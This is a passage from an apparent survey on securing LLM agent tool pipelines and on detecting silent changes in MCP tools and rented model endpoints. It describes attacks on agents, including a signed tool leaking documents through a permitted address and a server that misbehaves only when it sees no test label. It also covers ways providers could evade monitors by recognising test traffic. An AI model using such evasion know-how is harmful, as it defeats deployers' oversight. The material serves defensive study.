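*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, first released in January 2026) also proposes combining signatures with a Merkle log, but each signature covers a manifest describing a single tool call, including the tool, the requested access and the time. Before the tool runs, the deployer's own system checks the manifest against written rules, signs it with the deployer's key, verifies the signature and logs it.

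They tested this with three language models on artificial batches of up to 50,000 manifests. In four simulated settings, such as healthcare and finance, they inserted expired, altered and unauthorised calls. The system rejected 98.7% to 99.4% of them, and verification took less than 5 milliseconds on average. When they switched off signatures, the system wrongly accepted 18.7% of invalid calls, up from 0.8%. When they switched off checks on the time, it caught 22.8% of attempts to reuse an old call, down from 99.1%.

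These figures are weak evidence that the system is ready for use. Signature and expiry checks should reject every invalid call, so even a 1% failure rate suggests a fault in the software or the test. Only about 80% of verifications succeeded, partly because key revocations spread too slowly. If legitimate calls were among the failures, an agent would often be unable to work. The results are also hard to reproduce, because the table of experimental settings still contains placeholders, including for the number of runs and the signature method.

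More importantly for silent changes, the tool's publisher signs nothing. If the publisher adds a `bcc` field and the deployer's rules do not forbid the field, the system will sign calls that use it. The log would later help an investigator find the affected emails but would not show that the tool had changed.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, showed that a correctly signed tool can steal data. They built a tool that reads text from scanned documents by sending them to an outside service. It worked, but it also kept documents from earlier calls and hid them in later requests to the same service. In their example, a salary sheet is sent along with an invoice. The tool leaked data in all three trials, even though its signature and pinned key were valid.

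The tool also got past MCPGuard-Dynamic, a security program from Meta that controls which files and network addresses a tool can use. In every trial with its network controls active, the program blocked a transfer to an unlisted address. But it missed the hidden documents in all seven configurations, because the tool sent them to an allowed address. In a further test, the researchers generated 91 hostile variants. A list of allowed addresses stopped all 71 that contacted the attacker's own machine, but none of the 20 that used a permitted address.

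To prevent leaks, Aun and colleagues run each call in fresh copies of the tool and give each copy only the documents that its destination may see. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, but they designed the attacks themselves, so the method could do worse against other attackers. It also would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which told a mail service that was allowed to see the email to send another copy. Aun and colleagues exclude harmful commands to permitted destinations from their guarantees.

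All these experiments involved tools running on the deployer's machine. The operator of a remote server can log one version of its code and run another, and a client can't detect this from a valid receipt. Detecting it requires proof of which code is running, usually from hardware. The log can only supply the hash to compare with that proof.

### Who would pay to read the log

A log also fails if nobody reads it, as when Fina's unauthorised certificates sat in public logs for up to eighteen months. *Add tamper checking to a package manager*, from transparency.dev, recommends telling authors about new releases, showing the public what changed and sending failed checks to people who understand the system, all of which take money or time.

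Reviewing changes would probably take a manageable amount of work. In Ameur and colleagues' sample of 39 MCP packages, existing tools changed 2,004 times in 21 months, or about 2.4 times per package per month. At the same rate, 20,000 servers would produce about 49,000 changes a month. That estimate is probably too high, since the sample consisted of official and popular packages. If software passed 1% of these changes to a person who spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take about 80 hours a month, or half of one full-time job.

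Publishers have a reason to pay for alerts about their own names. But a dishonest publisher will not report itself, so independent monitoring needs other funding. OpenSSF funded the work on rekor-monitor, Google runs Go's database, and one volunteer runs Source Spotter. Security companies such as Socket and Koi already look for hostile packages and publish what they find, which also advertises their products. Large deployers could share the cost of a monitor, since each would otherwise review the same changes separately.

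The platforms that list or host tools could most easily publish the tool definitions they see. OpenAI already scans the tools in its directory every day, and requests to the servers Smithery hosts pass through its gateway. Outsiders could then use the published definitions to check the platforms' decisions. Otherwise, a deployer would have to rely on a platform to report faults in tools that the platform itself had approved.

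## When a tool behaves differently behind the same definition

Pinning and logging a tool's definition does not reveal changes in the code behind the tool, so a deployer also has to check how it behaves.

### One call, two meanings

GitHub's MCP server offers a `create_repository` tool with an optional field called `private`. Kim and Kang (2026) found in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that when an agent omits this field and sends only a name, version 1.3.0 creates a public repository, while version 1.4.0 creates a private one. SamMorrowDrums (2026), the developer who changed the default, explained in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted* that automated workflows could otherwise accidentally expose source code and its history.

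The new default is safer, but it creates a risk for calls that are waiting to run. Suppose an agent reads the definition from version 1.4.0, sees that repositories are private by default, and correctly leaves the field out. While the call waits for a user's approval, the operator rolls the server back to version 1.3.0. The approved call is still valid, but it now creates a public repository.

Kim and Kang found similar differences in three other servers:

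| Server | Effect in the newer release | Effect in the older release | Did the relevant definition change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Creates a private repository | Creates a public repository | Yes |
| Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Closes a new resource to the public internet | Leaves it open | Yes |
| Reference Git server | Rejects a dangerous argument | Accepts it and creates a file | No |
| DBHub, a database tool | Refuses to write in read-only mode | Changes the database | No |

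A client that pins definitions would detect the GitHub and Azure changes if it fetched the tool list again before the call ran. It would miss the Git and DBHub changes, which were both security fixes. A deployer who compared only definitions therefore could not tell whether a server had the fix or had lost it by rolling back to an older release.

Kim and Kang describe no real accident of this kind, but they reproduced the GitHub problem with ordinary deployment software. They ran old and new copies of the server side by side, and a call written for the new release created a public repository whenever it reached an old copy. An agent can avoid this by always sending `private: true`, which both releases treat the same way. But with Git and DBHub, the agent has no safer way to write the same call.

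### Binding a call to the code it was written for

Kim and Kang propose a more general remedy called formation-consistent dispatch, which ties each waiting call to a particular release:

1. When the model writes a call, the application stores the definition the model read and a signed identifier for the release behind it.
2. The application may also record one other release as a substitute. A program first analyses that release's source code to work out what this particular call would do there. The release qualifies only if the effect stays within what the deployer approved.
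3. A gateway sends the call to the original release for as long as it is available. It uses the substitute only after the operator has fully retired the original.
4. A final check, just before the call takes effect, confirms that the right program received it. If neither release is available, the call fails and the agent has to write a new one.

They compared this with simpler rules on six waiting calls written for GitHub's version 1.4.0. Three of the calls set `private: true`, and three left the field out. They then retired that version and left 1.3.0 running.

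| Rule | Safe calls completed | Public repositories created | Calls needing new approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only on the original release (exact pinning) | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Allow the other release for every call | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 |

Six calls to one tool illustrate how the rules differ but can't show how often the difference matters. Exact pinning was just as safe and is much simpler. A deployer whose servers rarely change while calls are waiting would probably do better to use exact pinning and accept a few extra approvals.

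Formation-consistent dispatch also requires somebody to write and review an analysis for each tool. Kim and Kang's four analyses could process 29 of 32 official releases without being changed. The other three releases, all from DBHub, needed human attention because the developers had reorganised the code. In a test across several machines, the system added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call. With 32 simultaneous requests, it handled 63% as many calls as an unprotected system.

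A company can use this method for servers it runs, but not to check a dishonest remote provider, who could register one release and run another. The company has to judge that provider's tool by its behaviour.

### Calls with known answers

The most direct test is to make a call whose correct result the deployer already knows. The company with the email tool could send a message to its own test mailbox and check what arrives.

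*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this idea. When a deployer first approves a tool, the system generates up to 512 valid inputs and records the tool's answers. Later it sends some or all of these inputs again, ignores details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and raises an alarm if the average difference from the recorded answers exceeds a threshold.

The system was tested on four servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculation and scientific computing. Each server was replaced with one that had the same definitions but returned some wrong values, and an agent was given 16 tasks. Without checks, 93 of 1,476 calls returned wrong values, which affected 15 tasks. With checks, this fell to 20 of 1,159 calls and 9 tasks. The system raised no false alarms in 269 checks of the original tools. The benchmark's own score for task success was perfect in every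 case, so a deployer who watched only whether tasks finished would not have noticed the wrong values.

All 20 remaining errors came from two tools. One did calculations on a stored table of numbers, but the test inputs named tables that did not exist, so the original and altered versions returned the same error. The other took nested lists of requests, and the system could generate only seven different inputs for it. Repeating the same inputs would not have revealed the change in either tool.

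Each check took about 500 extra calls. A stricter comparison, which counted any difference as a complete mismatch, needed only 32 inputs per check and left 22 wrong calls in 8 tasks. It still made 8,412 test calls alongside 1,180 ordinary ones. A deployer who pays for each call would probably check once a day rather than during every task.

If a tool misbehaves on a share φ of inputs, the chance that at least one of m random test inputs reveals it is:

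1 − (1 − φ)^m

Testing a tool on 32 inputs gives an 81% chance of catching it if it misbehaves on one input in 20. Even 512 inputs give only a 40% chance if it misbehaves on one in 1,000. A system that averages differences can do worse, because its threshold must allow for normal variation. In a separate test by Chen and colleagues, changes that affected one input in 20 went undetected on 14 of 22 tools.

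### Replaying recorded calls

A deployer can also save calls from ordinary use and send them to both the old and new versions of a tool. Any unexplained difference between the responses raises an alarm. *Differential Regression Testing for REST APIs* used generated requests to make this kind of comparison across 17 versions of Microsoft's Azure networking interfaces from 2016 to 2019. It found nine faults in the services and five in their official specifications. One difficulty was separating real changes from trivial ones.

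A customer of a remote server usually can't run the old version, but can compare new responses with saved ones. Chen and colleagues did this for 59 tools on 16 public MCP servers, repeating the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, although every server's version number stayed the same:

- Three tools reported the weather, so their answers were supposed to change.
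- A tool that recommends Amazon cloud documentation drifted gradually until, by day 55, its responses had completely changed. Two other tools on the same server had not changed at all.
- Three tools gave different error messages after the researchers reinstalled the same versions. The packages accepted a range of versions of another library, and the installer had chosen a different one.

None of these changes was evidence of an attack, but they show that a tool's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same. Replay also produces alarms that somebody has to investigate, and at this rate a company with 100 such tools would have about one a week. Some tools are poorly suited to replay, since 16 of the 59 gave varying answers to identical calls from the start and ten others returned only errors.

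Replay can also repeat a call's side effects. If the company replays a saved `send_email` call, the customer gets the email twice. It should therefore replay only calls that read data, or use a separate test copy of the tool. The copy has to start from the same state each time. Chen and colleagues tested their system on a tool that adds to a running total, and even the unmodified version failed every check until they restarted it before each one.

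### Watching what a tool touches

Known answers and replay reveal only changes that appear in a tool's response, so they would have missed the blind copies that postmark-mcp sent. A deployer who runs a tool locally can also monitor its network connections, the files it opens and the programs it starts, and set an alert for anything not on an approved list.

*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines this monitoring with two other checks. Before an agent first uses a server, a language model writes test calls and judges the results. During use, the tool runs in a restricted environment that blocks unapproved files and network addresses and records what the tool does. After the server's first five calls, a language model checks for drift every three calls by comparing recent behaviour with those first five. It scores the drift from 1 to 5, and the system rejects the server if the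 score is too high. The model looks for signs such as a new network domain, an unexpected file or a request for an access key, but it is instructed not to treat a change alone as malicious.

In tests with six language models and 76 malicious servers, MCPShield stopped 95.3% of attacks on average, compared with 10.1% without it. For servers that became hostile after several normal calls, the rate ranged from 79% to 98% depending on the model. Most of this protection came from the restricted environment, which limits and records what the tool does. It accounted for 35 to 58 percentage points, compared with 1 to 27 for the drift score.

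False alarms varied much more. MCPShield wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless servers when it used GPT-4o-mini and 29.4% when it used Qwen3-235B. These rates are rough, because most of the reported percentages are multiples of 1/17, which suggests the researchers tested only about 17 harmless servers. The checks before first use consumed roughly 10 to 100 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) as normal use of the server. Each drift check added 29% to 78%, depending on the model.

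Monitoring a tool's connections requires control of the machine where the tool runs, so it does not work for remote servers. It also misses harm done through an approved connection, such as the blind copies postmark-mcp sent. The mail service's log would have shown those copies, and a list of the company's repositories would show that one had become public. Records like these are especially useful because the tool's author does not control them.

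### Comparing responses with a baseline

A customer of a remote server can still examine its responses. In *TrustShiftProbe*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor called SHIELD, which learns from a server's early responses and raises an alarm if a later one lacks data that was previously present, contains a number far outside its earlier range, or has new fields or an unusual number of records. These comparisons take milliseconds. SHIELD can also use a language model to judge whether a response is plausible, which adds one model call per response, but the main results do not rely on this step.

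Rostamzadeh and colleagues created 360 tasks with servers that returned genuine responses at first and then began returning altered ones, without changing their tool definitions. They tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In sessions where the agent received an altered response, the attack succeeded 69.5% of the time without SHIELD and 42.7% with it. The researchers attribute the high success rate to trust built up while the responses were genuine. Their results do not establish this, because they report no comparison with servers that returned altered responses from the first call.

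SHIELD worked much better for some tasks than for others:

| Kind of task | Attack success without SHIELD | With SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Browser use | 70.6% | 26.8% |
| Financial analysis | 73.8% | 28.9% |
| Navigation | 63.7% | 50.7% |
| Managing code repositories | 70.0% | 64.7% |

Repository tools return long and varied responses, which makes it harder to define what is normal. SHIELD also had trouble when a server returned genuine data about the wrong thing, such as another company's share price. This attack still succeeded 74% of the time because the response looked normal. When a server withheld data, SHIELD could detect the problem but not supply the missing answer, so the attack still counted as a success.

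SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest responses, a rate its designers call low. But the test sessions allowed up to 15 calls, and if false alarms were independent, a session with 15 honest calls would have a 70% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.923^15). The false alarms probably cluster in certain tools, which would lower that chance, but many users would still find the interruptions hard to tolerate.

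Like trust on first use, the method depends on the tool being trustworthy when monitoring begins. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* warns that a monitor may learn its baseline from an impostor unless the deployer first verifies the server's identity. An attacker might also let the monitor learn an accurate baseline, then change the responses slowly enough to avoid an alarm. Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested gradual changes, but not attackers who adjust the pace of those changes to evade the monitor.

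### A server that behaves well when checked

The strongest objection to testing is that a server may detect a test and behave properly during it. Tests often differ from ordinary use, for example by arriving at regular times, using invented names or repeating the same inputs. MCPShield labels its test calls as tests. One of the malicious servers in its evaluation tampered with files and contacted outside machines only when that label was absent.

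Deployers can make tests harder to recognise by sending them from the same account and network address as ordinary calls, with realistic data and at irregular times. It also helps to choose the inputs at random and keep them secret. Chen and colleagues built a server that answered half of all inputs correctly. When the server had the test inputs in advance, their system could never distinguish it from the genuine tool. With eight inputs drawn secretly from a set of 256, the system identified the genuine tool in all 160 trials. Secrecy helps less over time, because repeated tests can reveal the set to the server.

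Checking ordinary calls after the server has answered them is safer. Suppose a company uses a remote tool to look up prices. It could pick 5% of the answers at random and compare them with prices from a second provider. The server cannot treat the checked calls differently, because the company chooses them only after the server has answered. The company has a 95% chance of catching at least one false price if the server returns 60 of them, but only a 5% chance if the server returns just one.

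Limiting a tool's access helps even when nobody detects a change in the tool. DBHub's older release could change a database in read-only mode because the tool itself was responsible for enforcing that mode. If the deployer had given it a database account without write permission, the database would have refused the change whichever release was running. A deployer could likewise deny an agent's GitHub account permission to create public repositories.

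Some misconduct cannot be detected from outside. A remote email tool has to receive the text of each message to send it, and its operator can keep a copy without changing the definition, the response or the mail log. Tests would also miss a tool that misbehaves only on an input known to the attacker alone. The company can protect itself from copying only by limiting what it sends through the tool, for instance by using it for routine notices and sending confidential letters another way.

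## Testing whether a model endpoint still serves the same model

A deployer who rents a model sees only its answers, which vary even when the provider has changed nothing, so comparing hashes of the answers would constantly raise false alarms. Instead, the deployer has to collect a sample of answers, compare it statistically with an earlier or trusted sample, and decide how large a difference matters.

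### What a model name promises

Providers often sell a fixed version of a model, called a snapshot, under a dated or numbered name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that customers expect a model with such a name to stay consistent but have no practical way to check. The name normally identifies only the weights, so the provider can still change the precision, the serving software or the hardware without renaming the model. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, kept its name throughout Anthropic's serving faults of 2025.

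Several companies can host the same open model under the same name but with different settings. Chauvin and colleagues found signs of three changes to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at one host, Fireworks, between June and December 2025, even though the model's name includes a release date.

A model name can even come to refer to a different model. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with about twice as many weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting the change from outside and then finding it in the company's public changelog. A deployer could have learned of the change from the changelog, but an agent that kept sending requests would have received answers from the new model without an error message.

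Some providers also return a fingerprint with each answer, a code that should change when the provider alters its serving configuration. OpenAI introduced one called `system_fingerprint` in 2023. Larger providers also publish retirement notices, which give the date when a model will become unavailable. Deployers should record both, because checking them takes almost no effort. But the provider controls the fingerprint, and a fault the provider has not noticed may leave it unchanged.

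### Why identical prompts give varying answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the serving software converts these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which customers can often set. Suppose an email could begin with "Hello" or "Dear", and the logit of "Hello" is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "Hello" 73% of the time. At 0.1, it does so more than 99.99% of the time, and at 0 it always picks the token with the highest logit.

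Answers can vary even at temperature 0. A provider's machine processes requests from many customers in one batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the machine is. A different batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and rounding then produces slightly different logits. Two requests may also run on different hardware. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities of the first token fluctuated around a steady average.

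### Comparing two samples

Statisticians use a two-sample test to decide whether two sets of observations could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this idea to model endpoints:

1. The deployer chooses a set of prompts and fixes the settings.
2. A reference model answers each prompt several times.
3. The endpoint under test does the same.
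4. A program computes a distance between the two sets of answers.
5. The program shuffles all the answers together, splits them at random into two new sets and computes the distance again. It repeats this many times to find out how large a distance chance alone produces.

The p-value is the share of random splits whose distance is at least as large as the real one. If it falls below a threshold chosen in advance, such as 1%, the test reports a difference.

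The distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a single prompt, let y and y′ be two reference answers, and let w and w′ be two answers from the endpoint. A function k measures how similar two answers are, and E stands for an average over all pairs:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2 E[k(y, w)]

The distance is zero if answers from different sets resemble each other as much as answers from the same set. For example, suppose a prompt allows only "yes" or "no", and k is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. The reference returns "yes" 80% of the time and the endpoint returns it 50% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two endpoint answers match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer matches an endpoint answer with probability 0.5. The distance is therefore 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

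Whole sentences rarely match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions where two answers have the same token. With small samples, this simple measure worked better than more thorough measures, but it can miss differences that don't change the counts.

The choice of reference answers determines what the test can show. Answers that the same endpoint gave last month can reveal a change since then, but the deployer has to assume that the endpoint was serving the right model at that time, which is the usual weakness of trust on first use. To check the model's identity, the deployer needs answers from a trusted source, such as the published weights or the developer's own endpoint. Comparing answers that two customers received at the same time would show whether the provider treats them differently.

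### Eleven of 31 endpoints differed

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts asking the model to continue text from Wikipedia, and collected ten answers of up to 50 tokens for each prompt. The test's median power, meaning its probability of detecting a change, was 77.4% across quantised models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. It always detected a switch to a different model, except between members of the Llama family, where power fell to about 75% for some pairs.

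They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Providers commonly and legitimately choose between two standard precisions, so they accepted an endpoint if it matched the published weights at either one. Eleven endpoints matched neither, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

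The test could not determine why the endpoints differed. A provider might have compressed the model, changed its settings or made an error. At the time, only two of the nine providers disclosed optimisations that alter answers. One of the two was Together AI, which passed every test. Liang co-founded the company. The paper declares this interest and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

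Each audit cost less than $1, but repeating it every hour would be expensive. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly testing with this method would cost $146 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

A test needs fewer answers if the provider reveals how likely each token was. Some endpoints return log probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, calculated before temperature is applied. One request then gives several precise numbers instead of one randomly chosen token.

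Chauvin and colleagues send the prompt "x", ask for one token and repeat this several times. They average the log probability of each token and compare these averages with earlier ones. If a_i is the earlier average for token i, b_i is the new one, and n tokens appear in the results, the distance is:

S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|

As before, shuffling the results shows how much of this distance could be due to chance. A prompt as uninformative as "x" works because most changes to a model affect all its weights, and therefore its answers to almost any prompt.

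The researchers tested this on five open models and 290 altered versions of them, made by further training, deleting weights or adding random noise. They measured performance as the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, which would be 50% for random guessing.

| Method | Chance of ranking a changed model higher | Cost of hourly tests per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 91.5% | $0.14 |
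| 100 algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 67.0% | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning, one small adjustment of the weights based on one example. It had more trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power and changes the weights far less. The comparison used very small changes, so the low score for Gao and colleagues' test does not mean it would miss a switch to a different model.

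The main limitation is that many endpoints don't return log probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, only 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also make the method less convenient. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, but not through its own interface.

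The researchers monitored 189 endpoints that did return log probabilities, checking each one hourly for some period within a span of more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three of the suspected changes involved open models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

These changes are only suspected, because nobody outside the providers knows what happened. The researchers asked four providers about earlier findings. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Most of the suspected changes are unlikely to be due to chance, because a jump counted only if it exceeded the endpoint's recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. At least one was probably superficial, because the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities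 did not.

### Prompts on which two tokens are almost tied

The same research group developed the B3IT method for endpoints that return only text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which the two most likely next tokens have almost the same score.

Suppose the tokens "The" and "A" are tied for the highest logit, and an update raises the logit of "The" by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "The" rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need more than 100,000 answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99%, and a few answers are enough. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change becomes increasingly easy to detect on a prompt with such a tie. Detection becomes harder if one token is clearly ahead.

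Exact ties should almost never occur, but limited numerical precision and the small fluctuations in serving make near-ties behave like them. A tester can find them by trial and error:

1. Send many random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0, and keep those that produce more than one answer.
2. Choose five of these prompts and record 50 answers to each as a reference.
3. Later, collect three new answers to each prompt and compare how often each token appears.

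If several prompts each stop producing an answer they used to produce about half the time, the model has probably changed. In tests on altered versions of nine open models, B3IT ranked changed models above unchanged ones 90% of the time, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method, a version of Gao and colleagues' test at temperature 0, reached 88% for $67 a year. The claim that B3IT costs 30 times less comes from this comparison.

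The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They could not use the method on two Amazon endpoints for OpenAI's open models, because those endpoints hid the model's reasoning and therefore its first token. A tester may also have to search for new border inputs after each change, because the old ones may no longer produce ties.

In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including the Together AI redirect. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate from log-probability tracking. The trial was short and covered different endpoints, so the two figures give only a rough range.

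### When a reseller serves a different model

Some customers buy access through resellers, also called relays, that pass requests to other companies' models. A dishonest reseller can save money by charging for an expensive model and supplying a cheaper one. Customers can usually buy access from the model's developer as well, and use those responses as a reference for testing the reseller's.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two endpoints using very simple questions, such as asking for a random number, because models differ in which answers they give most often. The test uses 1,000 reference answers to each of five questions, collected once, and 50 answers to each from the reseller. A chi-squared test, a standard way to compare two sets of counts, gives a p-value for each question. A formula then combines the five p-values so that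 one very revealing question can outweigh four uninformative ones.

The evaluation covered 16 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in all 240 combinations of an advertised model and a substitute. With 250 requests, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four advertised models examined in detail. Each audit of these models cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and creating the reference cost at most $0.96 per model.

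The test can also give a positive result when the reseller serves the right model, because it is sensitive to system prompts and other settings. For some models, even minor changes to these triggered it. A positive result therefore shows that the reseller's endpoint behaves differently from the developer's, and the customer still has to find out why.

### When only some requests go to another model

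A provider could make substitution harder to detect by sending only a fraction of requests to the cheaper model. Suppose this happens to 5% of requests at random. The chance that a sample of 50 contains none of them is:

0.95^50 ≈ 0.077

So about 8% of such tests would include no substituted answers. Sampling 59 answers raises the chance of including at least one to 95%. But a sample of 50 contains, on average, only two or three substituted answers, which the test still has to distinguish from the 47 or 48 genuine ones.

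Miao and colleagues use the mix of answers from an endpoint to estimate the share of requests that a substitute model handles. Suppose the advertised model chooses the number 7 in 60% of cases and the substitute in 20%. If the endpoint chooses it in 56%, the substitute probably handles 10% of requests, since 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%. But with 50 answers, the measured 56% has a standard error of about 7 points, which is larger than the 4-point drop from 60%. The estimate therefore needs many more answers or several revealing questions. The researchers tested this part of their method only in simulations.

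Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. They also allow for honest providers that use different settings. Their test has four steps:

1. The auditor sends the endpoint 200 ordinary prompts, once each.
2. A trusted copy of the advertised model calculates how surprising each answer is. The surprisal of a token, s_t, is the negative logarithm of its probability. If H_t is the surprisal the model would expect at that point and σ_t² its variance, the score of the whole answer is z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²).
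3. The program finds the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the effect of settings that make all the answers more or less surprising.
4. It counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the endpoint if there are too many.

To set the limit, the researchers simulated honest endpoints with 16 to 19 combinations of settings, such as temperature and penalties for repeated words. For each combination, they found the count that 95% of honest audits stay within, and used the highest of these counts as the limit. The limit ranged from 5 to 8 answers out of 200.

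The tests used two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Each model's answers were mixed with answers from either its previous release or a cheaper model in the same family.

| Advertised model and answers | Detected at 5% substitution | At 10% | At 25% | Highest false-alarm rate at an honest endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, up to 30 tokens | 9% | 33% | 73% | 3.5% |
| Qwen, up to 400 tokens | 19% | 69% | 98% | 0.2% |
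| Gemma, up to 30 tokens | 29% | 89% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Gemma, up to 400 tokens | 95% | 100% | 100% | 6.9% |

A small share is hard to detect, as the first row shows. At 5%, only about ten of the 200 answers come from the substitute. The limit for short Qwen answers was 7, so the audit detected the substitution only if at least eight answers looked odd. Substitutes from other model families were much easier to detect. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replaced Qwen for 5% of answers, the audit detected it 76% of the time, even with short answers.

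The test almost always missed one substitute, the previous Qwen release served from its developer's own platform and generating long answers. It detected this substitute at most 7% of the time, even at 25% substitution and with 400 requests. The test could detect the same release from another host, so the serving settings can matter as much as the weights.

An audit costs less than $0.16 in requests and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. But the auditor needs the weights of the advertised model, so they can't test Claude or GPT-6 with this method. The trial used artificial mixtures, so it doesn't measure how often real providers substitute models in this way.

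Older tests did worse when they had to tolerate the same range of honest settings. Mei and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' test and another from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. At a 10% substitution rate, neither detected the main substitutes in short answers. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the rank-based test takes one answer per prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from a trusted local copy, then checks whether the ranks of the endpoint's tokens are consistent with chance. A minority of odd answers barely affects this overall comparison.

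### How many false alarms to expect

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per test sounds low, but an hourly test runs 8,760 times a year:

24 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 8.8

A deployer should therefore expect about nine false alarms a year for each endpoint. If real changes occur 0.86 times a year, as in the study of log probabilities, and the test detects them all, only about one alarm in 11 is real. The common statistical threshold of 5% would produce 438 false alarms a year. SSH users face the same problem with changed keys, although here the deployer can adjust the false alarm rate.

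The simplest remedy is to require two alarms in a row. If successive tests were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one per century and delay detection by an hour. But many tests share one reference sample, and if that sample is unusual, they will all tend to raise the same false alarm. The deployer should therefore collect a large reference sample and repeat any suspicious test with a fresh reference sample.

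*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 short requests every few hours, compares the answers with a baseline, and combines the p-values from successive comparisons into a running score. The score works like the winnings from a series of fair bets that the model has changed, so if the model has not changed, the score is unlikely to grow large, however often someone checks it.

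In tests on self-hosted models, the system detected four of five kinds of change at the next check, including quantisation and new serving software. It took 18 checks to detect the fifth, a small change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

An alarm can reflect a real change that has a harmless cause. In December 2025, the system flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In November, almost every check of the open model Kimi K2 at DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot AI, triggered none. A deployer would learn little from one more alarm at an endpoint that variable.

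### Where tests from outside fail

In 2025, Cai and colleagues examined how well such tests work against providers that try to avoid detection, for example by serving a quantised model or substituting only some answers at random. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), they concluded that software-only methods are unreliable against subtle substitutions. The newer tests are more sensitive but still have this limit. In Mei and colleagues' trial, endpoints serving weights compressed to four bits passed nearly every audit that used short answers.

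A provider can also recognise the test, because an hourly request consisting of "x", or the same five questions about random numbers, stands out from ordinary traffic. It could then send these requests to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would be risky, because other tests might expose the inconsistency, which would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That may deter a large company, but an anonymous reseller has less of a reputation to protect. The precautions that make tests of tools harder to recognise also help here.

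Some changes affect only certain subjects, such as Anthropic's hidden switch for some Fable 5 requests. A deployer should therefore include prompts from the agent's own work in the tests.

These problems matter less when the provider makes an honest mistake. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* distinguishes substitution from drift, in which an endpoint changes although the provider considers it unchanged. A provider in that position has no reason to disguise anything, so even simple, regular tests can work well. Most known incidents at large providers were of this kind.

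### Whether the agent's work has suffered

A statistical test can show that a model's answers have changed, but the agent may still do its job as well as before. Gao and colleagues compared their distance with differences in accuracy on programming tasks and found only a moderate relationship, with the distance accounting for 39% of the variation (R² = 0.39). Two models that failed nearly every task could be far apart because they failed in different ways. Conversely, an update that changes very little except the format of one tool call might stop the agent from working.

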